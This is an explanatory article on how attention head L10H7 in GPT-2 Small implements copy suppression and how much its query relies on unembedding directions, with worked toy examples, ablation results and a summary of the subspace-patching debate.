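# What attention heads read in the residual stream besides unembedding directions

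## What does it mean for a head to read something other than the unembedding?

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Much of its work on attention heads has used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve heads in each of its twelve layers.

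Late in a network, the residual stream already contains a provisional guess at the next token, and some heads may use it to attend to earlier occurrences of the guessed token. L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, both counted from zero) seems to work this way, and it then lowers the guessed token's probability, a behaviour known as copy suppression. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) worked out most of this mechanism in *Copy Suppression*. They also found that another part of the same residual stream vector, orthogonal to the guess, affects where the head attends, and they wrote that they were not sure what it represents.

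### The residual stream and the unembedding

At each position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the simplest case, a one-layer model without MLPs, where the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), a learned vector for its position, and the output of every head. Deeper models add each layer's output in the same way. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. In GPT-2 Small it has 768 dimensions. Directions in this space matter, but the individual axes have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes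 to it, without changing the model's behavior.

Saying that a layer "reads" from the residual stream means only that the layer multiplies the stream by a weight matrix. A head reads a direction if shifting the residual vector along that direction changes what the head computes.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The row for a token T, written W_U[T], is that token's unembedding vector. Its dot product with the normalised stream is the token's logit, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. So a large component along W_U[T] late in the network means the model is on its way to predicting T. GPT-2 Small complicates this slightly by using the same matrix for its embeddings, so W_U[T] also represents T as an input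 at the bottom of the network.

A researcher can also apply W_U to the residual stream in the middle of the network or to the output of a single head. This is the logit lens, and it gives "the model's current prediction" a definite meaning at any depth. McDougall and colleagues used it to identify which tokens the model was predicting at the input to L10H7. But the lens shows only what is relevant to the logits. Elhage and colleagues found that, in models with a wide residual stream, token embeddings and unembeddings lie mostly in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Layers can use the remaining dimensions to pass other information to one another, so there is little reason to assume that a head's input consists only of predictions.

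Before any component reads the residual stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that all of this except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's output. McDougall and colleagues used weights processed this way, so in their experiments LayerNorm only rescales each vector. In GPT-2 Small, it scales every vector to a length of √768, about 27.7.

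### How a head computes attention

A head works on pairs of positions. The destination token is the one that attends and receives the output; the source token is the one it attends to, at the same position or an earlier one. The head multiplies the destination's residual vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query and the source's residual vector by a matrix W_K to get a key, and the dot product of query and key is the attention score. Since both steps are linear, one can merge the two matrices into a single QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and write the score as

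s = qᵀ W_QK k

The vectors q and k are the full 768-dimensional vectors on the query and key sides, after LayerNorm, and the superscript T marks a transpose. Many texts instead use q and k for the shorter vectors that W_Q and W_K produce. The formula omits a constant divisor and some bias terms, but McDougall and colleagues found that these make little difference for L10H7. A softmax over the available source positions then turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one.

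The head multiplies each source vector by the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, weights the results by attention, and adds their sum to the destination's residual stream. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) describe the QK matrix as capturing where information comes from and the OV matrix as capturing what information moves. The puzzle about L10H7 concerns the QK side, specifically the query input q.

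In many newer models, the QK matrix varies with the distance between the two tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model with rotary position embeddings, which insert a distance-dependent rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K. The same pair of residual vectors may therefore increase attention at one distance and reduce it at another. GPT-2 instead adds position vectors to the residual stream. This keeps W_QK constant and simplifies the algebra, but it also makes position one of the things a query might contain besides a prediction.

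### Splitting the query input

Choose a token T and let u = W_U[T]. Any query input q separates into a parallel component, which lies along u, and an orthogonal component, which is everything else:

q∥ = ((q · u) / (u · u)) u

q⊥ = q − q∥

Because the score is linear in q, it separates too:

s = q∥ᵀ W_QK k + q⊥ᵀ W_QK k

This split is exact for every head and token. Finer splits work the same way. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues break W_Q and W_K into many simple pieces and write the attention score as a sum over all pairs of pieces, one from each matrix.

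The logit-lens score of T depends only on q∥, because q⊥ is orthogonal to u by construction. This makes the simple account of L10H7 testable. If the head attends to an earlier T purely because the model now predicts T, then the attention should come from q∥, and deleting q⊥ should leave it roughly unchanged.

However, the split depends on which token's unembedding vector is used. The same q has different orthogonal components relative to " love" and " war", and part of what is orthogonal for the first may be parallel for the second. An experimenter can therefore split the query once, using a single fixed token, or split it separately for every source token, using that token's own unembedding vector. McDougall and colleagues did both in different experiments.

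### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the unembedding vector of T is u = (1, 0, 0). The query input is x = (2, 3, 0). Multiplying the residual vectors of two source tokens by W_QK gives (1, 2, 0) for key 1 and (1, 0, 0) for key 2. To keep the arithmetic short, both keys share the same u, and we ignore LayerNorm for now.

The score for key 1 is 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, and the score for key 2 is 2·1 = 2. The softmax gives key 1 a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e²), or 0.998. Replacing x with its projection onto u, which is (2, 0, 0), makes both scores 2, so the attention divides evenly, but the logit of T does not change.

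| Query input | Score, key 1 | Score, key 2 | Attention to key 1 | Logit of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, (2, 3, 0) | 8 | 2 | 0.998 | 2 |
| Parallel component only, (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Orthogonal component only, (0, 3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 |

The prediction of T is the same in the first two rows, so the logit of T alone cannot explain why this head's attention collapsed. In the last row, the prediction of T is gone but the attention pattern is intact.

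The parallel component adds 2 to both scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. A component can therefore make up much of a score without affecting where the head attends, which is a reason to look at differences between scores. When McDougall and colleagues analyzed L10H7's attention in one family of sentences, they decomposed the difference between its scores for two competing names, not the score for either name alone.

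The parallel and orthogonal components' contributions to an attention score add up, but their separate effects on attention weights need not sum to anything meaningful. If a source token has a score of 6, with 3 from each component, and a hundred other tokens have a score of 0, the head gives that token about 0.80 of its attention. Deleting either component halves the score but reduces the token's share of attention to about 0.17, a drop of almost four fifths. A large drop in attention after an intervention therefore does not show that the deleted part supplied most of the score.

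LayerNorm complicates this example, because the logit of T stays at 2 only if the divisor stays fixed. If the model rescales each vector to length √3 (the three-dimensional counterpart of √768), the logit is 0.96 for the full vector and 1.73 once the orthogonal component is removed, because the remaining vector is shorter and LayerNorm stretches it more. Real models use this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a handful of neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that write almost exclusively to directions W_U hardly reads. These neurons lengthen the residual stream vector, so LayerNorm divides by more and every logit shrinks. The model becomes less confident, but its top prediction mostly stays the same. With the divisor held constant, some of these neurons kept only a small fraction of their effect on the loss. The result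 of an experiment on q⊥ can therefore depend on whether it freezes the LayerNorm scale, as McDougall and colleagues did in at least one of theirs.

### Three meanings of "beyond the unembedding"

"The head reads something other than the unembedding" can express at least three claims, some much stronger than others.

The weakest meaning is that the head reads something orthogonal to W_U[T], the unembedding vector of a single token T. In GPT-2 Small, this excludes only one of 768 dimensions. The 50,257 unembedding vectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another in that space, so a direction orthogonal to W_U[T] will generally still raise and lower the logits of other tokens. What the head reads may therefore be entirely a prediction about tokens other than T.

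This matters in practice because of tokens with related meanings. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases in which L10H7 attended to one token but most strongly suppressed another. In 90% of a large group of such cases, the two were variants of each other, and their average cosine similarity was 0.520 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). We can add to the toy model a second token, such as a plural of T, whose unit unembedding vector v has that same similarity to u and is about (0.52, 0.85, 0). The component of x orthogonal to u, (0, 3, 0), then contributes about 2.6 to the plural's logit. A researcher who tested only u would mistakenly report a non-prediction signal when the head was responding to a prediction of the plural.

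A stronger claim is that the head reads something outside the span of a few related tokens' vectors, meaning that no weighted sum of those vectors could produce it. The usual test projects the query onto that span and checks whether the attention survives. McDougall and colleagues count two tokens as related if they differ only in capitalisation, a leading space or a plural ending, if they share a root (as "drive" and "driver" do), or if one is a fragment that the tokeniser has split off the other. In the toy model, u and v span the first two dimensions. All of x lies in that plane, so on this stricter reading the head reads nothing beyond the unembedding, even though its attention fell from 0.998 to 0.5 in the one-token test. The result depends heavily on which tokens are in the set. If the set is too small, the part of the query outside the span still contains ordinary predictions. With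 enough tokens, the span would cover nearly the whole space and the test would be uninformative.

The third claim is that the head reads directions that hardly affect any token's logit. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix W_U finds such directions. It sorts directions in the stream by how much W_U scales each one, and a small singular value means that a step in that direction barely changes any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop sharply towards zero around the 755th of 768, and they treated the last twelve directions as an effective null space. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) uses a looser cutoff for LLaMA 2 and calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter version, that is 256 of 5,120 dimensions.

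The toy model can also show this case. Suppose every token's unembedding vector has a third coordinate of practically zero, the query input is now (2, 0, 3), and W_QK turns key 1 into (1, 0, 2) instead of (1, 2, 0). The scores are again 8 and 2, the attention is again 0.998, and deleting the orthogonal component again lowers it to 0.5. But with LayerNorm's divisor fixed, the deletion no longer changes any token's logit. The one-token test gives the same numbers in both versions, even though the head was reading a prediction of a related word in the first and something that is not a prediction in any ordinary sense in the second.

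Evidence for a stronger claim also supports the weaker ones. A signal orthogonal to the span of T and its relatives is orthogonal to T, and a signal in directions with singular values near zero is very nearly orthogonal to every unembedding vector. (This holds more loosely with the 5% cut-off, since some of those singular values may not be especially small.) But finding that a head depends on the component orthogonal to one token's vector gives little support to either of the stronger claims. In GPT-2 Small, the effective null space accounts for about twelve of the 767 dimensions orthogonal to that vector, so most of the directions where an unexplained signal could lie also affect some tokens' logits.

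### What 64 query dimensions leave out

A single head can use only a small part of an orthogonal component, which may have up to 767 dimensions. W_Q in GPT-2 Small has 64 rows, so it compresses the 768 numbers of the query input into 64. At least 704 dimensions of the stream are lost, and any part of q that lies in them contributes exactly zero to the score, whatever the key. Elhage and colleagues stress that heads in general work on small subspaces of this kind, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Each head's weights define a different subspace, which is tilted relative to the stream's original coordinates.

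The size of the orthogonal component is therefore poor evidence that it matters. If its direction were random, only about a twelfth of its squared length would fall inside the subspace that a given head reads. Directions in a trained network are not random, and an earlier layer may well write directly into the subspace that a particular later head reads, so the real share has to be measured. The useful thing to study is the part of q⊥ that W_Q does not map to zero. The rest may carry a lot of information for other heads and for the MLPs, but this head's attention cannot depend on it.

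The compression also means that two directions at right angles in the stream may not stay at right angles after W_Q. A head could map u and a very different direction to nearly the same query, so that both would direct its attention to the same source tokens. A signal in q⊥ might then duplicate the prediction in another format instead of adding new information. The split into parallel and orthogonal components is made in the residual stream, before W_Q is applied, so it can't by itself distinguish between these two possibilities.

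On any particular text, the number of relevant directions may be even smaller. The score for one source token depends on q only through its dot product with a single vector, W_QK k, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. With ten source positions, the attention pattern therefore depends on nine numbers computed from q. The orthogonal component can affect where the head attends in that text only by changing those numbers.

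## How far do unembedding directions explain copy suppression?

McDougall and colleagues illustrate copy suppression with the phrase "All's fair in love and war". By the time GPT-2 Small processes " and" in layer 10, earlier layers have written a prediction for the next word into the residual stream: " love", copied from earlier in the phrase. Head L10H7 attends from " and" to the earlier " love" and adds a vector that points away from W_U[" love"], which lowers that token's logit. Without this head, the model completes the phrase as "love and love".

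The head can make " war" more likely without raising its logit, by lowering the logit of " love". Suppose " love" has a probability of 0.5 and " war" 0.3. Lowering the logit of " love" by 1 reduces its probability to 0.27. Because the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, the probability of " war" rises to 0.44.

L10H7 also suppresses copying in ordinary web text. McDougall and colleagues searched OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, for the completions the model predicted much less well under mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over many texts. The top 5% of completions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample from this group, the same earlier token was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits it lowered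 most. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", for example, the head lowered the logit of " Adobe", which the model had mistakenly predicted where " passwords" came next. The sample contains only cases where the head helps a lot, so the 80% figure may not hold for the rest of its behavior.

Copy suppression also accounts for two earlier findings. Some heads in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the correct name in sentences about two people, and "anti-induction" heads lower the logit of the token that would continue a repeated sequence, such as " Obama" after "Barack Obama … Barack". McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both behaviors. Among heads with positive scores on both, those with a higher score on one tended to have a higher score on the other. L10H7 had the highest scores.

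### What the head writes

To study the output separately from the attention, assume that L10H7 attends to a single source position and that this position holds information about only one token. The logits that the head adds are then one column of the matrix

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

where W_E is the embedding matrix and MLP₀ is the first MLP layer. The matrix has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The column for " love" lists what happens to every token's logit when the head attends to " love", and its diagonal entry is the effect on " love" itself. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. For 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%.

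A large share of the exceptions are function words such as " of", " that" and " the". Their unembedding vectors tend to be shorter than average, and one occurrence of " the" gives little reason to expect another, so there is less copying to suppress.

The matrix contains the effective embedding, MLP₀(W_E), instead of the original embedding, W_E. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found that later layers often get a token's identity from the output of the first MLP layer and depend less on the original embedding. McDougall and colleagues checked this by deleting W_E from the residual stream immediately after that layer. Over 3,000 documents, the model's average loss (its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model does not need the original embedding after this point. To compute a token's effective embedding, they switched off the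 attention layer before the MLP, which kept out information from neighbouring words.

The result holds fairly well on real text. In 78.24% of cases where L10H7 gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. Most of the head's benefit comes from what it writes directly to the logits. Removing this direct path raised the loss by 0.0102, while removing every path through later components raised it by 0.0016.

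Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the output side in another way. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts that state a falsehood and then begin the same sentence again, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The unmodified model gave the true answer in 412 of 10,000 cases. When they increased tenfold the attention that L10H7 and L11H10 (another negative head, one layer later) pay to the false word, the count rose to 5,274. Boosting randomly chosen heads in the same layers had no comparable effect.

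The two heads seem to suppress whatever the model is about to copy, true or false. When Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the first sentence instead of a false one, the same intervention made the model less likely to repeat it, and its accuracy fell below 70%. This is good evidence about what the heads write, but it doesn't show how they find the word, because the intervention multiplies attention weights that the heads have already computed.

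### What attracts its attention

For the attention side, McDougall and colleagues used the QK matrix in a similar way:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

Each row takes one token's unembedding vector as the entire query input and lists the attention score for every possible source token, with effective embeddings as keys. If the head attends to the token the model is predicting, the row for " love" should have its highest score in the column for " love". For 95.72% of tokens, the highest score in the row is on the diagonal.

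The test could also give high diagonal scores for a reason unrelated to copy suppression. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so L10H7 might just match identical tokens, as some heads do, attending from one " love" to another regardless of what the model predicts.

McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with effective embeddings as both queries and keys. By layer 10, a token present at a position is better represented by its effective embedding than by its unembedding vector, so a head that matches identical tokens should do at least as well on this version. L10H7 does worse, as the median rank of a token in its own row falls from 1 with unembedding vectors as queries to 64 or lower with effective embeddings. L3H0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, has a median rank of 2 on the second version.

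So L10H7 distinguishes a predicted token from one that is merely present. The distinction is incomplete, because a rank of 64th out of 50,257 is still far above chance, and some matching of identical tokens probably remains. But the control makes it hard to attribute the 95.72% to the shared matrix alone. The unembedding version of the test also picks out the right kind of head in GPT-2 Medium. When McDougall and colleagues ran it on every head in that model, the two that stood out most were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name in sentences about two people.

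The key side of this calculation is an approximation too, because by layer 10 a source position in real text carries more than its token's effective embedding. McDougall and colleagues took the completions where L10H7 helped most and the two source tokens it attended to most in each. They replaced each of the two key inputs with its projection onto the token's effective embedding. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before the change, and the median drop was 0.09. The median drop was 0.06 when they instead used a vector from a separate run of the model in which each position could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text. The key side therefore seems to depend also on information from the surrounding words, or on a fuller representation of the token than its effective embedding.

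### The copy suppression-preserving ablation

The weight calculations use artificial inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested how much of L10H7's behavior on real text is copy suppression. They designed an ablation that deletes everything else the head does, then measured how much of its effect remained.

The ablation changes the vectors that the head collects from the source positions in two ways:

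1. For each destination, the logit lens gives the probability of every source token as the next token. The ablation keeps the vectors from the 5% of source tokens with the highest probabilities and replaces all the others with their averages. This is the QK part.
2. It projects each remaining vector onto the unembedding vector of its own source token and keeps the result only if it lowers that token's logit. This is the OV part.

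In the example, the destination is " and". The lens gives " love" a high probability there, so the first step keeps the vector from " love". The second step keeps only the part of that vector that suppresses " love", so the head can't promote " war" or pass on any other information.

The score compares the ablation with removing the head's direct effect altogether. For each completion, McDougall and colleagues computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move away from the originals. They averaged it over OpenWebText, once for the copy suppression-preserving ablation (D_CSPA) and once for mean ablation of the direct effect (D_MA). The share of KL divergence recovered is

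1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

It equals 1 if the ablation leaves the model's output unchanged and 0 if it does as much damage as removing the head.

| Ablation of L10H7 | KL divergence recovered |
|---|---|
| OV part only | 81.1% |
| QK part only | 95.2% |
| Both parts | 76.9% |
| Both parts, in the 1% of completions where the head matters most | 88.1% |

Most of the loss comes from the OV part. Some of the head's output lies outside the source token's own unembedding direction, presumably in part because the head also suppresses plurals and other close variants of the token. The QK part on its own loses less than 5%, so vectors from source tokens that the model is not predicting contribute little to the head's effect.

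These percentages depend on the metric. The full ablation recovers 82% of the head's net effect on loss, but errors in opposite directions cancel in a net figure. When each change in loss is counted by its size, regardless of sign, the share falls to 45%, although it is 73.3% in the most extreme percentile. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many completions where the head isn't very useful. L10H7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it. KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens with a very low probability, even when one of them is the correct answer, and the ablation discards the head's effect on many such tokens.

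L10H7's score of 76.9% is the highest of any head in the last three layers, but these ablations also recover more than half of the KL divergence for many of the other heads, most of which are not copy suppressors. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of copy suppression, and 76.9% is weaker evidence than it would be if unrelated heads scored close to zero.

### Predicted tokens and unembedding vectors

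The 95.2% for the QK part supports a weaker claim than the simple account, in which L10H7 finds " love" by reading the component of the residual stream along W_U[" love"]. The ablation uses the logit lens only to choose which source tokens to keep. The head still computes its attention weights on those tokens from the full residual stream, including everything orthogonal to their unembedding vectors. McDougall and colleagues describe this filter as weaker than a projection based on the model's weights.

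The ablation result shows that L10H7 attends to predicted tokens, but not which part of the residual stream it uses to find them. A head could find " love" without reading W_U[" love"] at all, by responding to some other direction that earlier layers write whenever they predict " love". The logit lens would still give " love" a high probability, the filter would still keep it, and the head would still attend to it. If the head's attention weights and output matched L10H7's on every text, the ablation would give the same 95.2%.

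The QK weight analysis rules out this extreme case. When an unembedding vector is the entire query input, L10H7 responds in the right way for almost the whole vocabulary. But the test measures ranks, which don't depend on the length of the query. The calculation gives the unembedding vector the full length that LayerNorm gives the query input. If the query input in a real text had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with W_U[" love"], the parallel component would be a fifth as long and would contribute a fifth of the score that the calculation assigns it. Every token would keep its rank, so the 95.72% would stay the same, even though the rest of the query could contribute more to the attention than the parallel component does.

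The head can use unembedding vectors to find tokens, and on real text it attends to tokens that the model is predicting. These two results don't establish that the head uses unembedding vectors to find those tokens on real text, or that they are its main way of doing so. Establishing that requires intervening on the query and seeing whether the attention changes.

The head's usefulness to the model doesn't favor the simple account either. McDougall and colleagues don't know why copy suppression heads form. They suggest that these heads may reduce overconfidence, counteract naive copying by earlier heads, or cancel the model's tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The last explanation can't account for similar heads in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

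Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, provide some evidence that Pythia models learn to copy repeated names before they learn to suppress them. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Early in training, a group of heads copies the repeated name into the prediction, and the 160-million-parameter model picks the right name only 31.7% of the time. The head that later suppresses the repeated name then gives it less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted that head's final weights into the early model, they recovered part of the later improvement (35 to 68% across this model and two larger ones).

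This order fits the idea that suppression develops in response to copying, but doesn't prove it. If the idea is right, a suppression head needs a reliable sign that earlier heads are copying a particular token. The token's unembedding vector is an obvious candidate, but anything else the copying heads write along with it would work as well. Training would not favor the unembedding vector just because researchers find it easiest to read.

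The researchers who discovered copy suppression say they were convinced for a long time that the unembedding vector was the head's main query input, because they had only run experiments that made it look that way. They discovered the mistake when they restricted the query to unembedding directions and lost much of the head's effect.

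## How much of the head's attention survives when its query is limited to unembedding directions?

McDougall and colleagues discarded most of L10H7's query input and recomputed its attention from the rest. In their simplest version, the attention score of each source token T depends only on the component of the query input along W_U[T]. The head still collects the same vectors from the source positions, but weights them by the new attention pattern. On OpenWebText, this version recovers only 25% of KL divergence.

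The QK part of the copy suppression-preserving ablation recovered 95.2%, but it used the head's own attention weights on the tokens it kept, while the projection has to reconstruct those weights from the predictions. So L10H7 attends mainly to predicted tokens, but the query's component along a token's own unembedding vector isn't enough to reproduce how much attention the token gets.

Writing u for W_U[T] and k for the key-side vector at T's position, the projected score is

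s = (q · u) × (uᵀ W_QK k) / (u · u)

The first factor is essentially T's logit under the logit lens, and the rest doesn't depend on the query input, so each source token's score is its current logit multiplied by a fixed sensitivity. This intervention gives each source token its own query, whereas an ordinary head compares a single query with every key. A prediction of " prison" counts towards " prisons" only to the extent that it raises the logit of " prisons".

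McDougall and colleagues also examined the attention weights directly, using the same completions and source tokens as their key-side test. Projecting the query onto each token's unembedding vector greatly reduced attention in many cases, so the low recovery isn't due only to the KL metric.

The recovery score tracks attention only loosely, so a recovery of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the attention survives. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If an intervention multiplies the head's effect on every logit by f, the share recovered is 1 − (1 − f)², which is 25% when f is either 0.13 or 1.87. There are two solutions because too much attention lowers the score as well as too little. A real projection weakens the head in some texts and strengthens it in others, so neither number is an estimate for L10H7.

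### Including related words

The simplest projection often missed cases in which L10H7 suppresses a proper noun or a word similar to the predicted one. The head also suppresses words related to the token it attends to. In 42% of the cases where it attended strongly to a source token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most but was not the first. The first was usually a related token, such as the plural. For example, after "America's private prisons … the biggest private", the head attends to " prisons" and suppresses " prison" the most. In another text, the tokeniser had split "Berkeley" in two, and the head attended to "keley" and suppressed " Berkeley".

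The cosine similarity between the unembedding vectors, 0.52 on average, explains only part of this. If the head wrote a vector opposite to W_U[" prisons"], the logit of a relative with an equally long unembedding vector would fall only 52% as much as the logit of " prisons". For the relative's logit to fall the most, the head must also be writing something else. McDougall and colleagues speculate that the algorithm is better described as semantic copy suppression, which lowers the logits of the attended token and its relatives.

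If the query side works the same way, projecting onto one vector discards part of a legitimate signal. Suppose the model predicts " prison" and the text contains " prisons". With the same cosine similarity, a query along W_U[" prison"] keeps only 52% of its length when projected onto W_U[" prisons"]. The second version of the intervention therefore projects the query onto the span of the unembedding vectors of T and all its relatives, which preserves all of this signal. The test is still strict because a family of ten tokens spans at most ten of the 768 dimensions.

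McDougall and colleagues made another change at the same time. For every token in the vocabulary they learned a scale a and a bias b, so that the score became

s = a (Pq)ᵀ W_QK k + b

where P is the projection onto the span for T. With both changes, the intervention recovers 61% of KL divergence.

### What the fitted parameters may contribute

The fitting uses two parameters per token, or 100,514 in all. McDougall and colleagues tested on texts they hadn't used to train these parameters, so simple memorisation can't explain the improvement. But they report only the combined result, so it's unclear how much of the 36-percentage-point gain comes from the related words and how much from the fitting.

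The bias gives a token more or less attention regardless of the query. The discarded part of the query contributes q⊥ᵀ W_QK k to the score, and a fitted bias can restore the average of this term for each token across many texts. It can also capture L10H7's tendency to suppress some kinds of tokens more than others, which doesn't show how the head reads predictions.

A learned scale can reproduce the part of the discarded contribution that varies. In the earlier example, a token got half of its score of 6 from each component, and deleting the orthogonal one reduced the attention from 0.80 to 0.17. A scale of 2 brings it back to 0.80, so the intervention would seem to recover all of the attention, even though the real head gets half of the score from the deleted component. The scale can compensate like this whenever the two contributions rise and fall together, and McDougall and colleagues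 found that their importance is correlated across prompts.

The 61% therefore measures how well one can predict L10H7's effect from the model's predictions of T and its relatives, together with the identity of T. The share that the head derives from those unembedding directions could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because the fitted parameters may partly be repairing damage caused by the projection.

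### Losses on the key side

Treating the keys as effective embeddings, the other half of the simple account, also loses information. The key-side projection reduced attention by a median of 0.09, but in a quarter of the cases the drop was at least 0.19, nearly as large as the average attention of 0.21 before the projection.

The median drop was only 0.06 with the context-free residual state, which comes from the run in which no token could attend to its neighbours. This state contains what the first ten layers compute from a token alone, so layers after the first MLP seem to add something that L10H7 uses. The remaining 0.06 probably reflects missing context, although switching off most of the model's attention may also make the residual vectors unusual in other ways.

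This matters for the 25% as well. McDougall and colleagues describe the recomputed attention as using only the unembeddings in the residual stream and the exact source tokens in the context. If they also reduced the keys to token identities in that step, some of the lost KL divergence comes from changing the keys rather than from removing the orthogonal part of the query.

### Damage from the projection itself

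A query that points along a single unembedding vector never occurs in training, so the head might fail because its input is unusual rather than because information is missing. This is less of a problem for an attention score than for most computations because the score is linear in q. If the LayerNorm scale stays fixed, the projected score is exactly what the parallel component contributed to the original score, whereas an MLP could respond to an unusual input in an entirely new way.

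The order of projection and normalisation matters. If a researcher projected the residual stream onto one direction and then applied LayerNorm, the result would always have a length of 27.7. A token that the model barely predicts would produce the same query as one it predicts with near certainty, so the head would lose its most important information. McDougall and colleagues wanted to preserve the confidence of the predictions, which suggests that they projected after normalising, but they don't state the order.

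The softmax is also nonlinear, so changing one token's score changes the attention that every other token gets. Heads often give much of their attention to the start marker when they have little else to attend to, even though that marker is not a likely next token in the middle of a text. Suppose the marker scores 5, " love" scores 4 and ten other tokens score 0. Then " love" gets 0.26 of the attention. If a projection reduces the marker's score to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, " love" gets 0.83, more than three times as much, although the head reads the prediction of " love" exactly as before. In the second version of the experiment, a single fitted bias for the marker could undo most of this change.

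The projection also sets the orthogonal component, q⊥, to zero rather than to its mean. Part of q⊥ may be nearly constant across texts, and deleting that constant can change the attention pattern considerably even though it carries no information about the text being processed. Replacing q⊥ with its mean, as mean ablation does for a head's output, would separate the effect of removing the constant from the effect of removing information about the text. If attention then survived, its loss under projection would be due to the missing constant.

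KL divergence probably favours the simple account. Changing one token's logit by a small amount δ adds about ½p(1 − p)δ² to the divergence, where p is the token's probability. With δ = 1, that is 0.125 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.0005 for a token with a probability of 0.001. The metric therefore gives most weight to changes in likely tokens, for which the parallel component should be large. Even so, the projection recovers little. A score based on loss could still be quite different, as it was for the copy suppression-preserving ablation.

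### The dispute over subspace interventions

Researchers have debated more generally whether changing one direction in a vector shows what a network uses that direction for. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which replaces a vector's component along a chosen direction with the component from a run on another input. They showed that a patch can have the desired effect even if the network doesn't normally use the direction. Such a direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but which no later layer reads, with a dormant part, which later layers would respond to but which hardly varies. The patch transfers some of the variation in the disconnected part to the dormant part.

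Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. Patching the diagonal direction between these two with its value from another input x′ changes the hidden values to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x). The output is then x′, as if the network normally used this direction to carry the input.

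Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences about two people and trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP so that patching it would turn the model towards the wrong name. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once they removed the disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. Patching a direction they trained in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% without its disconnected part. A reduction above 100% reverses the preference. They recommend working in the residual stream because no earlier component can send information past it at the same position. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the training overfits a small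 dataset.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the toy network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the true carrier of the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would reject the true carrier too. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that including some of these directions does not make a representation suspicious. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

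The toy example favours Wu and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the illusory direction take over the role of the faithful one. Their case for real models depends on the reasonable assumption that MLPs and attention heads can be treated as separate units.

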